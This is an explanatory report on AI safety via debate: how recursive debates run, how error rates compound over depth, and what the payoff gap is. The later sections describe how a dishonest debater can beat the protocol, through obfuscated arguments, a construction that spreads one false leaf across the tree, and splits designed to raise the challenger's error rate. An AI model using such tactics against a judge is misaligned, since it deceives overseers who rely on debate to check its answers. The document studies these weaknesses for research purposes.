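# How small errors accumulate in deep recursive AI debates

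## Recursive debate and the mistakes its participants can make

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check themselves. Two systems argue over an answer in front of a judge, usually a human, and the judge's decision is the training signal for both. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In a recursive debate, the debaters split the disputed claim into smaller claims, continue with one of them, and repeat this until the claim is small enough for the judge to decide directly.

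Most training methods need a person who can either do the task or recognise when a system has done it well. Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot's backflip, which a person may be unable to control but can judge by watching. For some tasks, people can do neither. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, compares this situation to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. This would encourage lazy and incorrect answers, and it would work no better on an AI system that knew more physics than its evaluators.

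Debate adds a second system that looks for flaws in the first one's answer. An alleged flaw may be hard to assess, so the first system may look for a flaw in the objection, and so on. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a large software change. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function through and cites the documentation of a library it uses. The second replies that the documentation describes a different version of the library. A human can look up the version without having read the code. The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. They regard whether it holds in any given setting as an empirical question.

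### How a recursive debate runs

In the original game, each debater states an answer, the two take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. When Barnes and colleagues tried free-text debates with people in all the roles, the dishonest debater could often dodge questions and steer attention away from the weak part of an argument. They therefore changed the rules so that each new round dealt with one disputed point from the round before, and the winner of the last round won the whole debate. An argument consisted of two to four supporting claims within 250 characters.

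Theoretical work uses a simpler form with fixed roles. The defender says the current claim is true, and the challenger says it is false. The defender splits the claim into q subclaims and answers each one. The challenger picks one subclaim to dispute, and it becomes the current claim at the next level. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this process using an aggregator and a decomposition tree. The aggregator is a simple rule, accepted by all parties beforehand, that computes the answer to a claim from the answers to its subclaims. The simplest aggregator is AND, which makes a claim true if all its subclaims are true. Repeated splitting produces the decomposition tree, which has a width q, the number of subclaims at each split, and a depth d, the number of levels. The judge can settle any of the claims at the bottom, called leaves, with a single question.

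A long computation makes a good example because every part of it is exact. Suppose a deterministic program, in which each state of the memory determines the next, runs for T steps, and the defender claims to know what the memory contains at the end. The judge can check one step by hand but cannot run the program. The defender first states what the memory contains after T/2 steps. This yields two subclaims: the program gets from its start to the stated midpoint in T/2 steps, and it gets from the midpoint to the claimed end in another T/2. The challenger says which subclaim is false. The defender then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out.

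Irving and colleagues describe this game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat halving as the natural way to decompose any computation, with width 2, AND as the aggregator and depth d = log2 T. For a computation of T = 1,048,576 steps, d is 20. The full tree contains more than two million claims, but one debate visits only 21 of them, and the judge looks at a single step (own arithmetic).

The halving game works because, at every level of the tree, the defender can split a true claim into two true halves by stating the real midpoint, while any split of a false claim leaves the challenger at least one false half to choose. If both halves were true, the whole claim would be true. The defender has to commit to the midpoint before hearing which half the challenger will dispute; otherwise a dishonest defender could tailor it to that half. Irving and colleagues found that commitment helped the honest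 player in a small experiment where two programs revealed six pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% when the liar could adapt the lie during play.

Simple halving also requires each step to be deterministic. If steps involved some randomness, a dishonest defender could pick random outcomes that each looked plausible but together gave an extremely improbable result. Irving and colleagues accept that simple halving fails in that case.

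### What debate can decide under perfect play

Irving and colleagues studied how much a debate could settle in principle by replacing the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They proved that for every problem in the class PSPACE, there is such a judge for which optimal play over a polynomial number of moves gives the right answer. PSPACE contains all yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if that takes exponential time. Examples include deciding who wins a board game with a limited number of moves and counting the prime numbers below some very large number.

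The proof uses statements built from the phrases "there is" and "for all". A judge without debaters can answer only questions solvable in polynomial time. With one debater who supplies evidence, the judge can also confirm statements of the form "there is an x that passes my check", which make up the class NP. If a second debater can reply to x, the judge can confirm statements of the form "there is an x such that for all y the check succeeds". Each further move adds another "there is" or "for all". By a standard theorem of complexity theory, any PSPACE problem can be rewritten as a chain of these phrases, with polynomially many alternations and an easily checked condition at the end. The chain can be read as a game in which the defender chooses the value at every "there is" and the challenger chooses the value at every "for all". The defender can force a win exactly when the statement is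 true.

The chain comes from repeatedly halving the program's run. "The program gets from A to B in T steps" means the same as "there is a midpoint M such that, for both halves, the program gets from the start of the half to its end in T/2 steps". Halving again adds another "there is" and another "for all". A machine with s bits of memory, including its place in the program, has at most 2^s states, so a deterministic run that has not stopped after 2^s steps must be in a loop. Halving 2^s down to 1 takes s levels.

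The general theorem therefore needs polynomial depth only because it covers computations that can be exponentially long. Depth is logarithmic in the length of the computation, T, so doubling T adds one level. A million steps need 20 levels, whereas a computation that passes through every state of a 1,000-bit memory could need about 1,000 (own arithmetic). This matters in practice because the chance that something goes wrong grows with the number of levels. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy and do not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE.

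### What the theorem takes for granted

The result assumes debaters who have unlimited computing power and make no mistakes, and a judge who has limited powers but also makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues list the unlimited debaters and the error-free judge among the simplifications that later theory should relax.

The assumption of unlimited computing power matters most when the challenger chooses which half to dispute. To pick the false half with certainty, the challenger has to know the real midpoint. If the defender's midpoint differs from it, the first half is false; otherwise, the second half is. A challenger can find the real midpoint by running the program if it has a million steps, but not if it has 2^1,000. Li and colleagues point out that finding the flawed subproblem may take far more computation than producing the subproblems did, and they call this a serious obstacle for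 any debater with bounded resources. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports this difficulty in debates between people. It took the form of obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know are flawed although neither can find the flawed step.

Even a debater with ample computing power can make slips. Irving and colleagues concede that no practical system can play optimally. They hoped that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss an argument but would not try to mislead, though they called this hope "far from a solid argument".

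In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. An approximate equilibrium allows for imperfect play, because a player might still gain by changing, but by no more than a small amount α. Some debate protocols need related concepts. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, and the other sees it and responds as well as possible. A dominant strategy is best whatever the opponent does, which is a stronger requirement. Li and colleagues designed their protocol so that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. How small α must be to ensure this depends on the payoff gap, which is the difference in expected reward between answering the top question truthfully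 and answering it falsely.

### Four kinds of mistake

A bad decomposition is a split whose subclaims don't settle the claim. In the halving game, a defender makes one by describing the midpoint incompletely, for example by omitting the contents of one memory cell. Both halves may then be true as stated even though the program never gets from the start to the claimed end, because the first half holds for one value of the missing cell and the second for another. An exact aggregator can reject such a split, and under the rules of Li and colleagues the defender then loses immediately, even if the original claim was true.

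The mistake is harder to catch in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano give an example in which an honest debater's argument about floating icebergs contained one node that would probably have lost before the judge. The debater would have had to rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy from both water and air. Dishonest debaters exploited the same weakness by framing a problem wrongly and then making claims that were each true. To fix this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round about which answer the claims in that round support. An opponent can dispute the answer to that question like any other, so a bad decomposition becomes a false subclaim.

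The challenger can also choose the wrong subclaim to dispute. Suppose the defender's account of the million-step program is right up to step 699,999 and wrong at step 700,000. The first half, which ends at step 524,288, is true, and the second is false. A challenger who disputes the first half is attacking a true claim, and a defender who makes no further mistake will win even though the top-level answer is false. The selection error ε is the chance, at each level, that a challenger facing a false claim disputes a true subclaim.

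A debater may also give a wrong answer to a subclaim. For example, a defender whose final state is correct may miscopy one digit of the midpoint state. The claim about the first half is then false, because a deterministic program reaches only one state after 524,288 steps, and a challenger who notices can continue the debate on that half. The defence error δ is the chance at each level that a defender of a true claim commits to a false subclaim in this way.

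Some protocols ask for probabilities instead of plain answers, so mistakes can vary in size. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a prover splits the claim, an estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, and the prover continues on one whose probability looks too high or too low. An estimator that gives a true subclaim a probability of 0.6 is off by 0.4. The scoring has to discourage such errors, and a plain win-or-lose rule does not. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim with a 98% chance of being true. In 98 cases out of 100, a debater who says 99.99% would beat an honest one who says 98%. They therefore use a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by stating the probability it believes.

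Finally, the judge may give a wrong verdict at the bottom of the tree. Suppose the disputed step adds 58 and 67, and the defender claims that the result is 115. A judge who forgets to carry the one will agree. A judge told to compare only the last digit will also agree, even without making a mistake, because the correct sum, 125, also ends in 5. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a study of a person checking a single model's claims, depend separately on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Arithmetic is also easier to judge than some disputes. In one of the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano examined, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between a probability of about 100% and one of 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater,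 which they thought was probably too much to ask. However, the judge of a halving debate gives only one verdict, while the debaters can make mistakes at each of 20 levels.

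## The optimistic case: errors add up only along one path

Occasional mistakes may do little harm in a recursive debate, because a single debate covers only a tiny part of the argument tree. Irving and colleagues describe this part as "a single line of most contentious points". In one of their examples, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether Bob is right about the passport service. Neither debater discusses the beaches, the weather in each month or the merits of Hawaii, although a complete answer would depend on all of them.

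The debaters can leave out so much because refuting one of the opponent's arguments is enough to win. In competitive debates between people, a debater loses points for leaving any argument unanswered. Irving and colleagues warn that judges may find it unintuitive for a single refutation to decide the debate. If Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still be tempted to side with Bob.

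A tree of width q and depth d has q^d leaves, but the debaters make only d choices on the way to one of them. In the halving debate about the million-step program, the defender states 20 midpoints and the challenger makes 20 choices. They make no claims about the rest of the tree, so they can't make mistakes about it. The number of opportunities for error therefore grows with d, not q^d.

Irving and colleagues suggested adding randomness to their theoretical model to describe approximately optimal play. A simple way to do this is to hold the challenger's selection error ε and the defender's defence error δ constant across levels.

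### When only the honest player makes mistakes

Suppose the top claim is false and its defender plays perfectly. At each level, the challenger disputes a false subclaim with probability 1 − ε. One wrong choice loses the debate, because the defender makes no mistakes afterwards. The challenger must therefore choose correctly d times in a row, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^d. By the same reasoning, a defender of a true claim beats a perfect challenger with probability (1 − δ)^d (own arithmetic).

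At 20 levels, a challenger with a 1% error rate per level catches a false claim with probability 0.82. At a 5% error rate, the probability is 0.36. When mistakes are rare, the chance of making at least one is close to the sum of the chances at each level. For 20 levels at 1% each, the sum is 20% and the actual chance is 18% (own arithmetic).

These probabilities also determine when a defender does better by answering the top question truthfully. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a truthful answer has an expected score of (1 − δ)^d and a false answer has an expected score of 1 − (1 − ε)^d. The truthful answer scores higher on average when (1 − δ)^d + (1 − ε)^d > 1. If ε and δ are equal, this requires (1 − ε)^d to be above one half, which holds up to a depth of 68 at an error rate of 1% and up to a depth of 13 at 5%. In the halving game, 68 levels would cover about 3 × 10^20 steps of computation,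 and 13 levels would cover 8,192 (own arithmetic).

Wider splits can reduce the depth. If the defender divides the program into 32 parts at each level instead of 2, a million steps need 4 levels instead of 20. However, the challenger then has to find the false part among 32, which is probably harder than choosing between two. If the challenger's error rate per level is 1% with two parts, the wider split is better for the challenger as long as the rate with 32 parts is below 4.9% (own arithmetic). In a more extreme case from Irving and colleagues, a debate about the best holiday destination needs only two moves, however many destinations there are, if the judge can compare any two. One debater names a place, and the other names a better one if it exists.

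### When both players make mistakes

The calculation so far is pessimistic about the honest player's chances because it assumes the opponent never makes a mistake. If the same training produced both debaters, their error rates should be similar. If a debate wrongly moves to a true subclaim, a mistake by the defender can then return it to a false one.

A two-state Markov chain describes this situation. It is a process that moves between two states, here "the current claim is true" and "the current claim is false", with chances that depend only on the present state. A true claim leads to a false one at the next level with probability δ, and a false claim leads to a true one with probability ε. Let t_k be the probability that the current claim is true after k levels. Then

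t_(k+1) = (1 − δ)t_k + ε(1 − t_k) = ε + (1 − ε − δ)t_k.

If one debate starts from a true claim (t_0 = 1) and another from a false claim (t_0 = 0), the same ε is added in both, so it cancels when one equation is subtracted from the other. The difference between the two probabilities starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 − ε − δ at each level, so after d levels it is (1 − ε − δ)^d. With a reliable judge, the defender wins exactly when the last claim is true, so this difference is also the payoff gap (own arithmetic).

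The gap is positive at every depth as long as ε + δ < 1. At 20 levels it is 0.67 if both error rates are 1%, and 0.12 if both are 5%. The chain assumes that the challenger always notices when the defender of a true claim commits to a false subclaim. If the challenger missed a share ε of these mistakes, the factor per level would be (1 − ε)(1 − δ), and the gap at 5% error rates would rise from 0.12 to 0.13 (own arithmetic).

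When both players have a 5% error rate, the truthful defender wins 56% of 20-level debates and the liar wins 44%. In the one-sided calculation, a liar with perfect technique did better than an honest player at the same depth. When the rates are equal, each mistake switches the current claim between true and false, so a second mistake undoes the first. About 36% of 20-level debates contain no mistakes, and another 20% contain an even number of them and still end correctly (own arithmetic).

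### Why training needs a gap and not a majority

A defender can win most debates with a false claim and still do better with a true one. Suppose the challenger makes mistakes at 5% of levels and the defender at 1%. In a 20-level debate, a defender with a false claim wins 59% of the time, so the judge's verdict in these debates is wrong more often than right. But a defender with a true claim wins 88% of the time, so answering truthfully still raises the expected reward by 0.29 (own arithmetic).

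This comparison matters because debate is a training method. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the system only has to state its answer, and no one needs to run the debate. A wrong verdict during training therefore adds noise to the reward but does not itself give a user a wrong answer. In the zero-sum games that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define, each player tries to increase its average payoff over many questions. Adding the same amount to the reward for every answer would not change which answer is best, so a high win rate for false claims does no harm if true claims win even more often.

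Irving and colleagues make a similar point about the board game Go. An amateur can't judge individual moves by professionals, but can watch one game and guess that the winner is probably the better player. Many games give better evidence than one. With both error rates at 5%, a truthful defender would win about 561 of 1,000 debates at 20 levels, and a lying one about 439. Chance would typically shift each total by about 16, so the difference is clear over 1,000 debates, even though a single debate is very weak evidence (own arithmetic).

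Conversely, a debater can win every round without learning anything true. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same yes-or-no question comes up repeatedly. The first debater gives an answer and chooses one of two arguments for it. The good argument leads the judge to the correct answer whatever the second debater replies. With the bad argument, the judge adopts whichever answer the reply supports. Suppose the second debater always agrees with the first. In a quarter of cases, the first debater begins with the wrong answer and the bad argument, wins, and has no reason to change, so it keeps winning with the wrong answer. If the second debater always objects, the first makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

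Lechner and colleagues measure each debater's regret, which is how much less reward it got than it could have. They prove that the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets, because any wrong answer means that at least one debater had a better move. Either the first could have given the right answer with a good argument, or the second could have exposed the wrong one. Training can correct such mistakes only if the better move gets more reward on average. When later play is noisy, the payoff gap measures how much more reward a truthful top-level answer gets.

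A judge's random mistakes reduce the gap only once per debate. If the judge gives the wrong verdict with probability η, whichever side is right, the gap becomes (1 − 2η)(1 − ε − δ)^d. A judge who is wrong 5% of the time reduces a gap of 0.67 to 0.60, as much as one extra level would if both players had a 5% error rate there (own arithmetic).

This calculation averages over many verdicts, and wrong verdicts can do more harm to a system that draws firm conclusions from individual ones. In ordinary online learning, where a system answers questions one at a time and sees the correct answer after each, the extra mistakes can be kept roughly in line with the number of false labels. Lechner and colleagues show that learning from debate can be much more fragile, because the system sees only verdicts and never the correct answers. For some problems, k wrong verdicts force mistakes in proportion to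 k times the number the best learner would make with a reliable judge. Their result assumes debaters who cooperate to learn the right answers, and it concerns the worst case, where the wrong verdicts can come at the most damaging moments. It doesn't contradict the formula for random errors, but it shows that the formula describes only the reward signal, not everything a learner may do with it.

### How much depth the gap can bear

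Since d = log2 T in the halving game, the payoff gap there is a power of the computation's length T:

(1 − ε − δ)^(log2 T) = T^(−c), where c = −log2(1 − ε − δ).

The exponent c is about 0.03 when both error rates are 1%, and about 0.15 when both are 5%. The gap therefore shrinks polynomially, with a small exponent, as the computation gets longer. The table shows results for different depths, calculated for this report.

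| Levels | Steps covered by halving | False claim caught, ε = 1% | False claim caught, ε = 5% | Payoff gap, ε = δ = 1% | Payoff gap, ε = δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.015 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 0.37 | 0.006 | 0.13 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | about 10^301 | 0.00004 | 5 × 10^−23 | 2 × 10^−9 | 2 × 10^−46 |

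The columns for caught claims assume a defender who never makes a mistake, and the columns for the gap assume that both players do.

A smaller gap takes more debates to detect, and a rule of thumb from statistics is that the number needed grows with one divided by the square of the gap. Making a computation about a thousand times longer adds 10 levels to the halving game. Training would then need about 1.5 times as many debates at an error rate of 1%, and about 8 times as many at 5% (own arithmetic). Both increases are modest compared with the increase in the computation's length.

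By contrast, the hardest problems in PSPACE can need a depth that grows polynomially with the size of the question, and a constant error rate then makes the gap shrink exponentially with that depth. A program that passes through every state of a 1,000-bit memory needs a debate about 1,000 levels deep. Even with both error rates at 1%, detecting the gap would take more than 10^17 debates (own arithmetic). The theorem of Irving and colleagues still holds for perfect players, but players with this error rate would get no usable training signal from these debates.

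To keep the gap constant, the error rate per level has to fall in proportion to 1/d. If ε and δ sum to a/d for some constant a, the gap is (1 − a/d)^d, which approaches e^(−a) as d grows. At 20 levels, error rates of 1% each give a gap of 0.67. To keep this gap at 1,000 levels, each player could err at only one level in 5,000 (own arithmetic). A hundredfold increase in depth requires error rates a hundred times lower, but a hundredfold increase in the length of a computation adds fewer than seven levels to a halving debate, so slightly better players can make up for it.

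Errors accumulate more slowly in some protocols than in the halving game. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debates over Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. Suppose the defender claims the output is 0. At an AND gate, the defender points to an input that is supposedly 0. At the OR gate below it, the challenger points to an input that is supposedly 1. They take turns until they reach an input bit, which the judge looks up. The judge reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth. Since only one player chooses at each level, equal error rates of 1% over 20 levels leave a gap of 0.82 instead of 0.67 (own arithmetic).

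The same work shows that a judge needs to read very little, even for problems in PSPACE. One player writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, and the other points to a single gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number and three values, which is about 23 bits for a circuit with a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this method to the judge's own computation and prove that, for everything efficient debates can decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits logarithmic in the size of the question.

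The players can still make many mistakes even when the judge reads only a few bits. The first player has to write down about a million values, and one wrong value loses the debate if the opponent finds it. With an error rate of one in a million per gate, a player with a true claim would get every value right only 37% of the time (own arithmetic). Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming all-powerful players. A logarithmic number of judge queries therefore limits the human time required, but the players' errors have to be bounded in some other way.

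Errors can add up across the whole tree in any method that relies on evaluating all of it. In amplification, a training method that Irving and colleagues compare with debate, a person splits a question into parts, collects the AI system's answers to all of them, and combines the answers. If such a method evaluated the whole tree for the million-step program, with AND as the aggregator, a single wrong leaf answer would make a true top-level claim come out false. With an error rate of 1% per leaf, practically every claim, true or not, would come out false. To accept true claims 82% of the time, the system could make at most one mistake per five million leaves, whereas a debater could make one per hundred levels (own arithmetic).

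### What the path model assumes about errors

The formula (1 − ε)^d has the same shape as radioactive decay, since each level removes the same fraction of the debates still on the right path. There is some evidence that AI systems fail this way on long tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. The agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Similarly, a challenger with an error rate of 1% would catch 80% of false claims at 22 levels and 50% at about 69 (own arithmetic).

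Ord later changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his conclusion that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on, which would make long chains safer than the formula predicts. The paper also explains that the data can't settle this, because tasks may differ in difficulty. If they do, the hard ones fail early and the easy ones remain, so the average risk appears to decline even if it is constant within each task.

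The same effect would appear in debates. Suppose half of all questions have a selection error of 1% and the other half 5%. At 100 levels, the challenger catches 19% of false claims, whereas a uniform error of 3% would give only 5%. But nearly all the catches are on the easier questions, and the challenger catches fewer than 1% of false claims on the harder ones (own arithmetic). A good average at great depth can therefore hide a group of questions on which lying almost always succeeds.

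By contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk of failure for AI agents increases over a task, and recommends planning for fewer steps than a constant failure rate would allow. Its numbers don't translate directly into a selection error. It gives an average reliability per step of 0.61 and projects a success rate of 0.42 for tasks of eight steps, whereas eight independent steps at 0.61 would succeed only 2% of the time (own arithmetic). The increasing risk is still a reason to doubt that an error rate measured in short debates will hold in deep ones.

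An agent's later steps may build on a growing record of earlier work, but the claims in a recursive debate get smaller at each level, which could make later errors less likely. In the halving game, a challenger first checks a midpoint half a million steps into the program, then one a quarter of a million steps into the disputed half, and so on. If the selection error starts at 5% and halves at every level, the challenger catches about 90% of false claims at any depth, compared with 36% at 20 levels for a constant 5% (own arithmetic). Under this assumption, almost all the risk comes from the first few choices. The assumption requires smaller claims to be easier to check, which is plausible for a program that the challenger can run but less certain for arguments in ordinary language.

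The model also treats mistakes at different levels as independent. A challenger with an average error rate of 1% could instead make all its mistakes on the same 1% of questions. It would then catch 99% of false claims at any depth, compared with 82% at 20 levels if errors were independent (own arithmetic). But a defender who recognised the weak questions could lie about them every time and win.

The model also keeps ε fixed however the defender chooses to split the claim. Irving and colleagues observe that a Go player who is behind has an incentive to start a large fight, because it raises the chance of winning even if it worsens the expected score. They expect the same incentive in a debate that rewards only winning, and suggest that a judge could reduce it by giving graded scores.

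When the defender's claim is false, an upset occurs if the challenger disputes a true subclaim. With both error rates at 1% and 20 levels, a truthful defender wins 83% of debates and a liar wins 17%. If the liar could find splits that raised the challenger's error rate to 11%, it would win 85% of debates, and lying would be worthwhile. If the challenger could only guess between two halves, its error rate would be 50%, and it would catch a false claim by a perfect defender in about one debate in a million (own arithmetic).

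## The pessimistic case: a long argument can hide its flaw from both debaters

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often leave the challenger guessing which subclaim is false by making an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw neither debater can find. The selection error then depends on which argument the dishonest debater chose, and the challenger can't reduce it by playing more carefully.

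Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best move in a debate can be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added evidence that liars can produce such cases often, in ordinary language, and in a form that is hard to distinguish from honest argument.

### The debates about physics

The evidence comes from debates between people. Barnes and colleagues used puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader has to work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. Both debaters understood the physics, but the judge did not. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten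 minutes on a debate.

Suitable judges were hard to find. Barnes and Christiano first recruited people through an online platform, but their judgements were poor, partly because they weren't paying attention. They then accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them attentive judges who knew less than the debaters, just as people might know less than a highly capable AI system. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the project. Debaters tried to win by any strategy they could think of, and the team changed the rules to favour honesty more.

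An early sign of trouble appeared when Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes and colleagues report that she was confident that without friction it had to squirt equally far from both, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that one of the pipes had a higher pressure, which would make its water squirt further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing overall, but recursive debate is meant to spare a judge who doesn't know the subject from weighing two large arguments against each other.

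Barnes and Christiano later wrote out dishonest arguments of this kind as trees, for questions about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They found no easy way to locate the flaw without reading every node, and at the early splits they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied.

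They also drew parts of two honest trees for comparison, which were also large. The tree whose leaves often required 99% confidence from the judge had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. The other had more than 20 nodes, and only one of its branches had reached a claim small enough to judge. A rough calculation shows why the judge must be so sure of each leaf in a long argument. If a conclusion depends on 60 independent claims and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge can be only 55% sure that all of them hold. To be 90% sure of the conclusion, the judge would have to be about 99.8% sure of each claim (own arithmetic).

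These trees are examples. Barnes and Christiano didn't measure how often such arguments win or systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, so their work provides no failure rate to use in place of ε. It does show that people who know a subject well can write a wrong argument and be unable to find the mistake in it.

### Two ways to hide a false step

Number theory offers an exact example of the problem. Suppose N is the product of two large, secret primes, like RSA-2048, a published challenge number with 2,048 binary digits. A computer can quickly show that N isn't prime without finding its factors. One way is to divide 2^(N−1) by N, which always leaves a remainder of 1 when N is an odd prime. For N = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This shows that 15 isn't prime without using its factors, 3 and 5 (own arithmetic). Finding the factors is much harder,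 and RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do it for numbers of this size.

Suppose a dishonest defender claims that N has no prime factors apart from itself. In Barnes and Christiano's version, the defender picks a number X and makes two subclaims, that N has no such factor below X and that it has none above X. The defender chooses X so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but a challenger who reliably knew which subclaim to dispute could factor N.

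The defender can ensure that only one subclaim is false at each level by limiting the debate to candidates up to the square root of N, a range that contains exactly one of the two primes. The debaters then halve the range until one candidate remains, which the judge can test by division. This takes about 1,000 levels, since the smaller prime has roughly 1,000 binary digits. A challenger who guesses at every level would find the prime in about one debate in 10^301 (own arithmetic).

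The other construction, also from Barnes and Christiano, works for any false claim F. It uses propositions that neither debater can settle and that both consider 50% likely to be true. The defender picks one of these, A, and makes two subclaims:

(1) A

(2) A ⇒ F, meaning "if A, then F"

Together, claims (1) and (2) imply F. An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, claim (2) is false if A is true, and claim (1) is false if A is false. So exactly one of them is false, but neither debater knows which.

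To defend any claim S at a later level, the defender picks a new 50% proposition P and makes the subclaims P ⇒ S and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S, which together imply S. If S is true, both subclaims are true. If S is false, then P ⇒ S is false when P is true, and (P ⇒ S) ⇒ S is false when P is false. Suppose the defender uses B to split claim (1) and C to split claim (2). The tree then has four leaves, and the truth of A, B and C determines which one is false:

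| A | Next proposition | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If the propositions are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter. After k levels there are 2^k leaves. Exactly one leaf is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

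This construction shows how to spread a falsehood thinly, but it wouldn't win a real debate by itself, because the leaves get longer at every level and a judge couldn't settle them without knowing whether the propositions inside them are true. For debates in ordinary language, Barnes and Christiano suggest a looser strategy. The liar looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the liar's answer is right and about 50% likely if that answer is wrong. The subclaim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. After many rounds, the liar is either defending something true or can assume many false claims, from which a wrong answer follows easily.

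### How small the chance of finding the flaw becomes

In these constructions, one of the q subclaims at each split of a false claim is false, and all of them look equally suspicious. The challenger picks a true one with probability (q − 1)/q, so this is the selection error ε. The chance of choosing correctly at all d levels is

(1 − ε)^d = (1/q)^d = 1/q^d.

Following a random path is therefore no better than picking one of the q^d leaves at random. Wider splits don't help here, although they could when the challenger was able to recognise the false part. The chance of reaching the flaw is about one in a million both for 20 levels of width 2 and for 4 levels of width 32 (own arithmetic).

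The reward for honesty becomes equally small. A truthful defender who makes no mistakes always wins, and a liar loses with probability 1/q^d, so the gap between their payoffs is also 1/q^d. In a halving debate about an argument of T steps, the gap is 1/T. Doubling the length of the argument halves the gap, whereas with both error rates at 1% it would reduce the gap by only 2%. Training would need about T debates on the same question to catch the liar once (own arithmetic). The million-step program is not at risk, because the challenger can run it.

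A random path works better when a lie requires many false leaves. Barnes and colleagues describe a debate about how many numbers in a large range have a certain property. The debaters know the true total for this range. Otherwise, they can count exactly in short intervals but only estimate in long ones. A liar who exaggerates the total can divide the excess evenly between the two halves at each split, and the estimates are too rough to show where the excess is.

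If the excess is 8, each of the eight intervals after three levels has an excess of about 1. From then on, every random choice halves the challenger's chance of still being in an interval with an error. If it takes 20 levels to reach intervals that the debaters can count, the challenger succeeds about once in 131,000 debates. With an excess of 500,000, a challenger choosing at random would expose the lie about half the time (own arithmetic).

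### Why the judge can't simply reject such arguments

If the judge rules against any challenger who can't point to a flaw, the liar wins almost every debate of this kind. If the judge instead rejects any long argument that the challenger insists contains a mistake somewhere, a dishonest challenger could defeat honest arguments, which may also be long and depend on every step.

The dispute about N shows both problems. The honest debater proves that N isn't prime by running a primality test and proving that the test is reliable. The liar can reply that this proof must contain a mistake, though it is unclear where. Barnes and Christiano point out that the honest debater's reply to the liar's argument has the same form. In each case, the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who thinks a flaw is too unlikely to matter, and another who thinks there is probably one somewhere. Every step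 in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one. If the dishonest argument has a million leaves and one of them is false, a judge who checks 1,000 at random has a 99.9% chance of missing it (own arithmetic).

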